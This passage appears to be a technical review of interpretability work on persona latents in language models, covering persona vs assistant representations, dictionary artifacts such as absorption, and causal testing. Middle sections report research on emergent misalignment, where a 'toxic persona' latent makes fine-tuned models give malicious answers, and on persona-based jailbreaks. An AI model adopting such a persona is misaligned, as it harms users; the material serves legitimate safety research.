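Most persona-specific latents appear in later layers, but layer 9 already has latents that distinguish speaking in character from speaking as the assistant. Danilov and colleagues describe two in detail. The table shows the share of samples in which each fires at least once. In a continued story, the model carries on from an opening without being asked to write a story.

| | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Requested story | Continued story |
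|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 4360 | 7.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 90.8% | 96.7% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Latent 133 | 4.3% | 100% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Latent 4360 separates the personas from the default assistant mainly by whether it fires at all. When it fires for the assistant, its average strength is 51.5, not far below the 55.3 to 69.8 for the personas. It is active on only 1–3% of tokens, mostly the last one before the response. It can't simply be detecting the instruction at the start of a roleplay prompt, because it also fires on requests for stories, which have no such instruction. Its low rate for continued stories suggests that it responds to a request to start speaking in character.

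Latent 133 is active on 21–43% of tokens, in continuous stretches of character speech. It is active less often for Jane, which fits her similarity to the assistant. Increasing either latent makes the writing more literary, while decreasing it brings back an assistant that announces what it is about to write. Danilov and colleagues call the state in which these latents are active "immersive simulation mode".

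The assistant sometimes enters this state without being asked to play a role. Latent 133 fired in 23% of the assistant's samples for stress and 16% for anger, and some of those responses contained stage directions.

To see what happens after layer 9, Danilov and colleagues computed the average difference between the residual stream in roleplay and in the assistant setting, which gave them a direction. They then steered six layer 9 latents, including these two, and measured how far the residual stream moved along that direction. It moved farther than when they steered random latents with the same cosine to the direction, and for five of the six latents the shift grew until layer 20. The model therefore seems to represent by layer 9 that it should speak in character, and later layers amplify the difference.

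### The check on Llama

Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B at layers 7, 15 and 23, with dictionaries from another research group. The number of latents present for the assistant and all four personas again fell, from 45 to 17 to 10. The share present for any one speaker fell from 42–57% to 22–42%. Llama also has a switch-like latent at layer 15 that fires in none of the assistant samples but in at least 99.8% of the persona samples.

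The two models differ in how quickly the assistant enters the immersive state. In ten-turn conversations with an emotional user, Gemma's latent 133 was strongly active from the first response, while Llama's latent started at zero and reached the level typical of personas by the fourth turn. With neutral users, both latents stayed close to zero.

This makes it unlikely that the main results are specific to Gemma or its dictionaries. But the check used the same prompts, personas and filters, so it can't rule out problems with the design.

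### How far the counts show progressive differentiation

The finding that stories lack the shared core is partly a result of the unevenness filter, which removes latents with a normalised entropy above 0.95. A latent that fires equally often for all five speakers has an entropy of 1 if it fires just as often in stories, and ln 5 / ln 6 ≈ 0.90 if it never fires there. It reaches the limit when its frequency in stories is about 17% of its frequency for each speaker, so the filter keeps equally shared latents only if they are rare in stories.

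The counts of shared latents (24 at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22) also exclude every latent common to all the settings. If layer 22 has more of these than layer 9, the speakers could have as much in common at both layers. Between layers 9 and 17 the count falls only slightly, but the shared latents drop from 22% of the total to 9%, mainly because the number of latents left after filtering doubles. At layer 22 they make up 5%.

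Danilov and colleagues also counted the latents shared by the assistant and the roleplay setting as a whole. The count rises from 30 to 44 and then falls to 24, but as a proportion of the latents compared, it falls throughout.

Much of the increase in latents comes from a single token, the newline just before the response. It accounts for 18 latents at layer 9, 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. At this token, the model predicts the first word of the response, which might be "Woof!" for Poppy and "(Whirring" for the robot. Some of the difference at later layers may therefore come from preparing different first words rather than from a general change in how the model represents the speaker.

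Most importantly, Danilov and colleagues compared the speakers at each layer separately and didn't match latents between layers. The falling counts could come from shared latents splitting into persona-specific ones, but also from some latents disappearing and new ones appearing, or from later dictionaries dividing an unchanged feature more finely. Three layers, with gaps of eight and five layers between them, are also a coarse sample for finding a split. When Balagansky and colleagues followed latents through Gemma 2, matched latents kept similar labels for only about five layers. Gemma Scope 2 has smaller dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 3, so it's possible to compare adjacent layers.

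### Depth without sparse dictionaries

Studies that compare whole residual-stream vectors find persona information at different depths, partly because they measure different things. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) compared statements that match a persona with statements that don't, and found the largest differences in the last third of the layers in three 32-layer models (Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B). They used 14 sets of statements about personality, ethics and politics. For extraversion, "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" matches the trait, and "I am quiet and don't socialize much" doesn't. At each layer, they reduced the last-token vectors to their main directions of variation and measured how well the matching and non-matching statements separated.

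The distance between the two groups was largest in layers 20–31. For agreeableness in Llama, it rose from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.6 at layer 31. However, residual-stream vectors get longer with depth, so this distance can grow even if the groups separate no better. The silhouette score compares distances within and between groups and isn't affected by vector length. It rose from 0.50 to 0.79, so the separation did improve, but much less than the distances suggest.

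The model in this study also only reads the statements rather than playing a persona. Statements that match a trait differ in content from those that don't, so the results show where the model distinguishes descriptions of people. It may distinguish its own roles at a different depth.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters and asked each character the same 240 questions. For each character that a model portrayed well enough, they averaged the residual stream over all response tokens. The main direction of variation between characters ran from fantastical ones, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant near the professional end.

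The assistant axis is the average vector for the default assistant minus the average for the characters. Moving a model's activity away from the assistant made the model more likely to take on other identities, and at high strengths often led to mystical, theatrical prose. This resembles the effect of latents 4360 and 133, and Danilov and colleagues suggest that the two findings are related. To represent the default assistant, Lu and colleagues also included prompts such as "Respond as yourself". Danilov and colleagues used no such instruction in their assistant setting, so some of the differences they found may come from having earlier text in the context, which Mei and Ma found could change many latents by itself.

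Lu and colleagues chose to do most of their analysis at the middle layer, but that choice doesn't show where personas are. The axis was similar to the main direction of variation at every layer, with a cosine above 0.60. They also limited how far a model's activity could move from the assistant, which worked best at later layers (46–53 of 64 in Qwen and 56–71 of 80 in Llama). It reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on the other tests.

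Other measures give different depths. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that neurons sensitive to personality are most concentrated in the middle layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) finds that persona directions change abruptly after one attention block, at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering the output of those blocks strengthened a trait substantially, and much more than steering other blocks did.

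### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Training can also change a model's persona without any instruction in the prompt. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it may start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) traced it to latents for certain kinds of character.

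"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" uses a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The paper compares each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning that made the model misaligned, and keeps the 1,000 latents that increased most. Steering with each of these showed that ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The latent with the strongest effect activates on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding this "toxic persona" latent to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

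The change in the latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main comparison. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the tests detected any misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that persona latents could increase or reduce misalignment in four open-weight models too.

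These latents affect what a model says as well as how it says it. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. The persona must therefore influence the content of the answer somewhere after the middle layer, but Wang and colleagues couldn't tell where because they had a dictionary for only one layer.

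### Averaging over a whole turn

A persona usually lasts for a whole response, but an ordinary dictionary describes one token at a time. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, instead average the residual stream over all the tokens of a turn,

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T,

and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Details that vary from token to token mostly cancel out, while properties of the whole turn, such as its topic or style, remain.

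Der and colleagues trained their autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B with 32,768 latents, of which an average of 128 are active per turn. Its relative reconstruction error on averaged vectors was 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an ordinary autoencoder. In one example, a response claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged latents included one for incorrect answers to puzzles about excluded digits, while the ordinary latents, summed over the turn, covered digits and arithmetic but not the error. The researchers chose such examples because they showed a contrast between the methods, so the examples show what the new method can find but not how often it does better.

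The method should help most with persona features that stay active. Latent 133 fires on about a third of the tokens in character speech, so averaging preserves much of its signal. Latent 4360 fires on about 2% of tokens with a strength of around 60, so its average is only about 1. A turn-averaged description could therefore miss the switch between assistant and character, even though the effects of the switch remain.

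Averaging can also make content and persona look more closely combined than they are. Suppose the model represents pirate speech on some tokens of a response and arithmetic on others, but never both on the same token. The average contains both, so the dictionary could learn a latent for pirate arithmetic that corresponds to nothing at any single token.

The method makes it easier to study several layers together. Der and colleagues built graphs that estimate how much each turn-level latent contributes to latents at later layers and to the output. At each layer, the graphs need only one set of latents per turn instead of one per token, which would make it practical to trace a persona latent's influence on later content in a long conversation.

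### Why one layer isn't enough

Many persona studies choose one layer for practical reasons. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) used layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter model because a public dictionary was available there and earlier work had found interpretable latents at similar depths. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses one layer per model, ranging from layer 12 to layer 20.

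A simple decomposition shows what such a study can and can't find. Write the vector at some layer for question q and persona p as

h(q, p) = content(q) + persona(p) + joint(q, p),

where the last term is whatever the other two can't account for. If the joint term is zero, the layer represents content and persona side by side. If it is large, the persona changes how the layer represents the question, whether by suppression, replacement or some other interaction.

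Measuring the joint term only at layer 12 can't show where content and persona combine. A large joint term means that they combined at or before layer 12, and a joint term of zero means that they combine later or not at all. Finding the layer requires measuring the joint term at several layers for the same questions and personas. Steering at layer 12, besides its other limits as evidence, can't identify the layer either, because a change in the output could arise at any later layer.

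Studying several layers isn't enough either if the method removes the joint term. Lu and colleagues average each character's vector over all the questions, which leaves only the persona term. Danilov and colleagues have suitable data, 100 passages for each of five speakers, but their frequency filter has a similar effect. A latent that fires only when Poppy talks about broken luggage would be active in about 1% of Poppy's samples, far below the required 40%. Their results therefore show where the speakers differ on average, which may not be where the speaker and the topic combine.

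Experiments that intervene at different depths come closer to answering this question. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain copied activations from one run of a model into another to study how personas affect answers to objective questions. They found that early MLP blocks turn the persona's tokens into richer representations, which middle-layer attention blocks then use to shape the answer. For refusals, the persona seems to act later. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona* (2026) reports that removing a persona direction in late layers restored refusals to their normal level, and concludes that the persona affects how the model expresses a refusal after computing it. The depth at which a persona interacts with the content may therefore depend on the task.

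*Persona Perspectives* (2026) proposes a more thorough kind of combination, in which adopting a persona changes how concepts relate to each other. The model could then represent a statement as false when it speaks as the assistant and as true when it speaks as someone who believes it. If so, a latent for false statements that researchers found using the default assistant might not fire on that statement when the model adopts the persona.

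## Are the splits and merges in the model or in the dictionary?

The assistant and its personas share fewer latents at layer 22 of Gemma than at layer 9, but each layer has its own dictionary, and even two dictionaries for the same layer differ. If a latent splits between two dictionaries for layer 9, the split can't come from a change in the model, because both dictionaries describe the same vectors. A split between layers 9 and 10 is therefore evidence of a change in the model only if it is greater than the splits between two dictionaries for one layer.

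Dictionaries can distort both persistence curves and overlap curves. A persistence curve compares the dictionaries of adjacent layers, giving the share of each layer's latents that have a match at the next layer. An overlap curve compares two prompts within each layer's dictionary, giving their Jaccard overlap. The same problem with a dictionary can therefore affect the two curves differently.

### A different random seed

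Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the outputs of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired latents between dictionaries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. When they trained nine, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

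Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicts its activity well. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fires on characters inside non-English words. So a latent for a format or a persona could disappear between two layers just because the second training run didn't learn it.

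The share of common latents fell with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones. The share was almost constant across the middle layers but lower in the earliest layers and in the last layer. A persistence curve would therefore tend to dip at both ends, even if the model changed no more there than in the middle.

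To measure how much the dictionary contributes, one can train a second dictionary for each layer and match its latents with those of the first. Suppose 42% of latents match between the two dictionaries for layer 9, and 30% match between layers 9 and 10. Then 70% of latents fail to match across layers, but 58% fail to match even when the layer stays the same.

Using the same seed for every layer doesn't fully solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 started from one seed, and they think the success of SAE Match probably depends on this. Latents that start in the same direction and train on similar vectors are more likely to learn the same feature, which reduces accidental turnover. But they may also match because they barely moved during training, as happened with the Pythia-160M dictionary in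 *Feature Lottery?*. A match that appears only with a shared seed is therefore weak evidence that a feature persists across layers.

This problem affects overlap curves less because both prompts go through the same dictionary. The seed can still change which common latents the dictionary contains, so training a few dictionaries per layer with different seeds would show how much of a small rise or fall is noise.

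### A larger dictionary

Some researchers hoped that large enough dictionaries would converge on a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units can't be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

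Inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction and sometimes made it worse. It improved when the latent added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and got worse when the latent duplicated something already there. Latents with no close match in the smaller dictionary (a cosine similarity below 0.7 in GPT-2) tended to help, and the rest tended to hurt. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

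Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, so a larger dictionary can produce apparent merges as well as splits. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A large one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active latent per input instead of two.

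The same thing could happen with three tasks and three formats:

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| What they represent | Tasks and formats separately | Each combination of task and format |
| Active latents per prompt | 2 | 1 |
| Overlap between two formats of the same task | 1/3 | 0 |

If layer 9 had the first dictionary and layer 10 the second, the addition latent would split into three, and each layer 10 latent would merge a task with a format. The overlap would fall from 0.33 to 0. These changes would suggest that the model combines task and format at layer 10, even if the vector at both layers is the sum of a task direction and a format direction.

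Giving every layer a dictionary of the same size may not prevent this. If layer 10 has fewer features than layer 9, its dictionary has more latents left over to represent combinations of features.

A check that needs no dictionary is to compare the vectors themselves. If h is the average vector for a task in a format, calculate

h(addition, multiple choice) − h(addition, plain) − h(capitals, multiple choice) + h(capitals, plain).

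If each vector is the sum of a task part and a format part, these parts cancel and the result is zero. If the result becomes clearly larger at layer 10, relative to the length of the vectors, the model has started to represent task and format jointly. This measures the joint term from the earlier decomposition of content and persona. It doesn't show which latents represent that term, but the term can't be an artifact of the choice of dictionary.

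Leask and colleagues also decomposed latents by training a second dictionary on the first one's decoder directions. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a latent for multiple-choice addition breaks down into "addition" and "multiple choice" with nothing left over, that latent is probably a product of the dictionary.

### Absorption and the first letter of "short"

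*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the first letter of a word as its test feature, so the right answer is always known. One latent at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to detect words that start with S, and does so fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word.

Another latent fires on "short" instead. To find out whether it also carries the first letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise words starting with S from the whole vector. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing only the part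 of it outside the classifier's direction had no significant effect. So the model still represents and uses the first letter of "short", and the move to another latent happens only in the dictionary.

The sparsity penalty favors such combined latents, and the arrangement works here because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If the features were independent, the dictionary would also need to represent "short" without the S, and the arrangement would fail. In a simulation with four features, the dictionary recovered all four when they were independent, but showed absorption when one occurred only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

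Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives splitting and absorption from a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. For two latents j and k with an angle θ between their decoder directions, −cos θ has to lie within the range of values that

fₖ / mₖ − 1

takes on inputs where latent j is off. Here fₖ is the activation of latent k and mₖ its average activation. If the latents are independent and sparse, fₖ varies from zero to well above its average while j is off. The range then covers everything from −1 to 1, and any angle is allowed.

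Let j be "dog" and k be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the expression is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both a general latent and a special case of it unless they have the same direction. Replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed (splitting) removes the conflict, and so does switching "dog" off for labradors (absorption).

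This is a strong reason not to treat a missing general latent as a fact about the model. The theory concerns an idealised dictionary without a real encoder's limits, and its condition is necessary but not sufficient. Still, Dorrell found no violations in 14 million pairs of latents from a real dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, on the kind of web text used to train it.

Violations appeared when Dorrell applied that dictionary to other layers, and were more common in more distant ones. They also appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code, but not on English Wikipedia. For example, a latent for French loanwords fires so widely on French text that it's always on when a certain grammatical latent is. This affects every comparison between languages, because an English prompt and its French translation may have different active sets partly because the dictionary fits French less well.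 The number of violations in each context would be an easily computed warning sign of poor fit.

Absorption would look like a drop in an overlap curve at layers where it's common, since a general latent can be active for one prompt and inactive for the other. It would look like splits in a persistence curve. Chanin and colleagues' classifier can detect both errors. If a classifier trained on plain additions still recognises multiple-choice additions from the whole vector at layer 10, but the addition latent is inactive on them, absorption is probably the cause.

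### A parent that comes back

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) predicts that general latents that disappear as dictionaries grow should reappear in still larger ones. If splitting depended only on dictionary size, they should keep disappearing. The paper assumes that a model's vectors are sums of a few elementary features, called atoms, and shows mathematically that larger dictionaries should then recover more and more of the common atoms.

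In one study, dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents were trained on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, which is much more stability than the usual examples of splitting would suggest.

The general latents did return in some cases. For inputs beginning with "a", the table shows how often the best general latent fired on three groups of them:

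| Latents in dictionary | Beginning with "ab" | Beginning with "ap" | Beginning with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" replace the general "a" latent. Their decoder directions still contain part of the general "a" direction, so that information is still present. The largest dictionary is large enough to include both the general latent and the specific ones.

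The dictionaries with up to 4,096 latents also had only 32 active latents per text, while the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly come from allowing too few active latents. Their models produce one vector per text, and they haven't tested the residual stream, so it's unclear how far this applies to comparisons between layers.

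Dorrell's theory instead implies that, with enough latents, splitting continues until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. Its conclusion probably differs from Peng and colleagues' because the two theories treat sparsity differently. Dorrell's dictionaries are penalized for activity, so replacing two perpendicular latents with one that points between them always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues' dictionaries have a fixed limit on how many latents can be active, and using fewer brings no benefit. Whether a general latent survives may depend on the training method as much as on the model.

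Both theories can be tested by retraining with more active latents and checking whether the split remains. It also helps to compare decoder directions, because apparent children of a split with clearly similar directions may each contain a piece of a parent that the dictionary had no room for. Among the latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine was 0.144 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the largest dictionary.

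### Sparsity that changes with depth

The best number of active latents (L0) also seems to vary between layers. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0–12 and about 50–100 in layers 13–25. The same L0 in every layer could be too high for early layers, making latents fire on the wrong cases, and too low for later ones, making latents miss many cases.

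Some training methods let the number of active latents vary between layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. One version kept the ten strongest latents at every layer, and another kept the 360 strongest across all layers. The second version kept 12–14 latents at most of layers 10–22 and an average of 0.9 at the last layer. In a version with JumpReLU, the number varied even more, from 1.4 to 28.5 per layer.

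Uneven sparsity can lower the overlap at a single layer, as in the earlier example, and an allocation like this one can create a peak in the overlap curve. Suppose that at every layer, the three strongest latents for each of two translations are specific to its language, and all the weaker ones are shared. With 14 active latents per translation, 11 are shared and the overlap is 11/17 ≈ 0.65. With five, two are shared and the overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. With three or fewer, the overlap is zero. The curve would peak in the middle of the model even though the model treats language the same way at every layer.

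The curve for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which peaks in the middle, comes from a cross-layer transcoder, and those usually use JumpReLU. Its baseline of unrelated paragraphs only partly corrects for this error, because the gap between the two curves can also change with the number of active latents. Karne's results for Gemma 3 are more reassuring because the overlap between paraphrases stayed roughly flat while the overlap between languages rose and fell, so a general effect of sparsity can't explain the whole pattern.

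Fixing the number of active latents is a useful check, but it doesn't make layers fully comparable. In Zhuo and colleagues' work, ten active latents per layer left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15–19. One could also match the layers by unexplained variance and let the number of active latents vary. A peak or dip that appears under both conditions is much more credible than one that appears under only one.

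### Latents that respond to particular words

A split can also be real but mislabeled. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning latents in the usual way, by comparing how active latents were on worked solutions and on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents with the largest differences.

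They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded at least weakly. Of the rest, they examined 248 more closely. For each one, a language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the latent, and rephrased reasoning in a way meant not to activate it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

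The sparsity penalty may favour such cues. Suppose reasoning text adds a cue of strength 1 along one direction and a varied component, also of strength 1, spread over 100 perpendicular directions at about 0.1 each. Even if the dictionary contains all these directions, the penalty lowers every activation by λ/2 and sets those below λ/2 to zero. If λ/2 is 0.3, the cue keeps an activation of 0.7 and nearly all of the varied component disappears.

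The models Ma and colleagues studied may still represent reasoning, perhaps spread over many latents. But their result is a problem for anyone who counts persona or format latents, since a pirate latent may only detect "Arr" and a multiple-choice latent may only detect "A)". If one latent for reasoning at layer 9 leads to separate latents for "wait" and "therefore" at layer 10, we learn little from the split about how the model reasons.

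In Gemma 3 4B, latents in the early and late layers concentrate more of their activity on a few tokens than latents in the middle layers do. On an overlap curve, prompts that share words should therefore overlap more at both ends of the model, and translations should overlap less. To test whether a latent responds to a pirate persona or to the word "Arr", one can put "Arr" into a news report and write pirate speech without it. If the latent is active only in the news report, it is responding to the word.

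### A network that has learned nothing

Some apparent structure would exist even in a transformer with random weights, because it still gives each token its own embedding and its residual stream carries that embedding to later layers. A dictionary trained on such a network could have a latent that fires on "panic", has a sensible label and persists for several layers. That persistence would reflect the architecture and the text rather than anything learned in training.

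Overlap curves also need a baseline from a randomly initialised copy of the model. Attention with random weights still mixes earlier tokens into later ones, so adding "Prompt:" would change the vector at every following word. Repeating Mei and Ma's wrapper test on this copy would show how much of the effect comes from mixing alone. The copy's blocks should add outputs about as large as the trained model's, because otherwise its embeddings would persist through too many or too few layers.

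### Training dictionaries to agree

The simplest way to reduce differences between seeds is to align dictionaries during training. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work by Marks and colleagues, who improved TopK dictionaries by training two with different seeds and forcing them to align. One could also train dictionaries independently and compare layers using only the latents that recur across seeds, but in Pythia-160M this would discard more than half of the latents, including some with good labels.

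Agreement between dictionaries isn't evidence that they are right. If absorption is optimal, as Dorrell's theory implies, then two well-trained dictionaries may both show it in the same places. Consistency training reduces random differences between dictionaries but not the biases they all share.

### Dictionaries with general and specific latents

Other designs target those biases by keeping general latents general. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the first group of latents has to reconstruct the vector alone, the first two groups have to reconstruct it together, and so on. A general latent in the first group can't leave gaps for later groups to fill without making the first group's reconstruction worse. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges latents in a tree, where a specific latent can fire only when its more general parent does.

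In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared several designs at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, including their own, AG-SAE, in which a latent can have several parents. They also tested each design's parent-child relations. A relation passed if it predicted activity on new text, the child improved the reconstruction beyond what its parents did, and a language model judged that the labels fit.

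| Dictionary | Absorption score (lower is better) | Relations that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, with relations found afterwards | 51.4 | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka | 12.7 | 25.4% |
| HSAE, with one parent per latent | 10.2 | 51.1% |
| AG-SAE | 9.2 | 69.6% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 18.8% |

All four alternatives greatly reduced absorption and explained about as much variance as the plain dictionary. The Tree SAE had the least absorption, though it also had fewer active latents, which Shen and colleagues consider an advantage on the absorption score. It also had the fewest relations that passed, so low absorption didn't guarantee meaningful relations.

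Cao, Nhat and colleagues found that two latents firing together is weak evidence that they are related. In one of their dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a latent for political words such as "Republican" fires only when a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" is on. The two are unrelated, and the time latent is barely active in those cases. The necessity measure that Balcells and colleagues used between layers should exclude many such cases, because it ignores weak activations.

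Even relations that pass the tests may not show that the model combined features between layers. One AG-SAE latent fires on references to an appellant in a lawsuit and has three parents, for appeals, for forms of the word "appeal" and for parties to a case. All three parents are active on 91% of the tokens where the child is. The child is active on 99% of the tokens where all three parents are, but on at most 38% of those where any one parent is. The child is almost a perfect AND of its parents, yet all four latents are in layer 13. If a researcher found the parents in one layer's dictionary and the child in the next layer's, it would look as if the model had combined them in between. So before attributing an AND merge to layer 10, researchers have to check that the combination isn't already present at layer 9.

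These designs should help with layer comparisons. When layer 10 really adds a new direction for multiple-choice additions, a Matryoshka dictionary tends to represent the change accurately, with one latent for addition in general and another for the new direction. But the published tests examine one layer at a time, and the Tree SAE has many latents that never fire, which would show up as disappearances in a persistence curve.

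### Comparing groups of latents

Because individual latents are unstable, one can also compare groups of them. Leask and colleagues linked each latent in a smaller dictionary to every latent in a larger one whose cosine similarity to it was high enough. They then swapped each connected group as a whole. For example, a parent and its two children would form one group, and the swap would exchange the parent for both children. On average, these swaps improved the reconstruction and reduced the number of active latents.

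Swapping doesn't work directly between layers because a feature's direction can drift, but one can test how well the later group's activations predict the earlier latent's activation. This test works for both absorption and an ideal split. In the absorption example above, the general latent equals the later addition latent plus 0.71 times the combined one, so the group preserves all the information. If even the whole group can't predict the earlier activation, the case that the model itself changed is much stronger.

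The choice of group is the weak point. A low similarity threshold can put unrelated latents in the same group by linking them through a chain of moderately similar ones, and a large enough group will predict almost anything. The test has to use new text and compare the group's predictions with those of random groups of the same size.

### Controls for a study of splits across layers

A split or merge that passes the following checks is probably in the model:

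1. Train the dictionaries for all layers on the same text with the same method and size, and report the number of active latents and the unexplained variance at each layer.
2. Train at least two seeds per layer, and compare the turnover between layers with the turnover between seeds.
3. Repeat the analysis with a larger dictionary and with more active latents.
4. Look for the same split or merge within each layer's own dictionary.
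5. Where a general latent falls silent, test whether a linear classifier can still find the feature in the whole vector.
6. For a claim that content and context combine, calculate the joint term from the vectors, without a dictionary.
7. Add the latent's favourite words to unrelated text, and remove them from text that should activate it.
8. Run the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights.

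## When is a correspondence between layers evidence of mechanism?

Suppose layer 9's latents for addition and the multiple-choice format merge into one layer 10 latent, and the merge passes every check on the dictionaries. Matching still shows only which latents are similar or active together. Researchers usually want to conclude that the model combines content and format at layer 10 to find its answer, but that is a causal claim.

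### Five premises

The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

1. The latents capture the features that their labels name.
2. The model's vectors change between the layers, and not just the dictionaries.
3. The layer 10 latent is active because of what the two layer 9 latents represent.
4. The model hasn't already combined content and format before layer 10.
5. Later layers use the combination to choose the answer.

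The checks on labels and dictionaries test premises 1 and 2. Premise 4 is harder to test. Looking for the combination in layer 9's dictionary helps, but the model could have combined the features at another token, and layer 10's attention block could have only copied the result.

Matching is weak evidence for premise 3, because latents can be active together without one causing the other. For example, layer 10's attention block could detect the format directly from the option labels A) to D). The layer 9 format latent would then be active whenever the layer 10 latent is, giving a necessity of 1, but removing the layer 9 latent would not change the layer 10 latent.

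Neither matching nor overlap tests premise 5, since neither involves the model's output. Two prompts can have very different active sets at layer 10 even if later layers don't use the difference. To test premises 3 and 5, researchers have to change the model's activity and measure the effect.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a latent's contribution. If removing the layer 9 format latent switches off the layer 10 latent, that supports premise 3. The deactivation test for feature flow works this way. If removing the layer 10 latent changes the answer, that supports premise 5. A negative result is harder to interpret, because another latent may have the same effect. Setting a latent's activity to zero can also put the model in a state it never normally reaches, as *reward-lens* (2026) cautions.

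Steering adds a latent's direction to the model's activations, often at more than its normal strength. It shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but not that they use it on ordinary prompts. When Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma at layer 9, most random directions also had enough effect to pass their filter.

Activation patching replaces activity from one prompt with activity from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Noising puts activity from a corrupted prompt into a clean one, to find out what is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts activity from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, to find out what is sufficient. The two can give opposite results for the same merge. Suppose two parent latents are both active on the clean prompt and neither is on the corrupted one:

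| Patch | AND merge | OR merge |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: replace one parent in the clean prompt | Later latent switches off | Later latent stays on |
| Denoising: restore one parent in the corrupted prompt | Later latent stays off | Later latent switches on |

Noising one parent at a time would miss an OR merge, and denoising one parent at a time would miss an AND merge.

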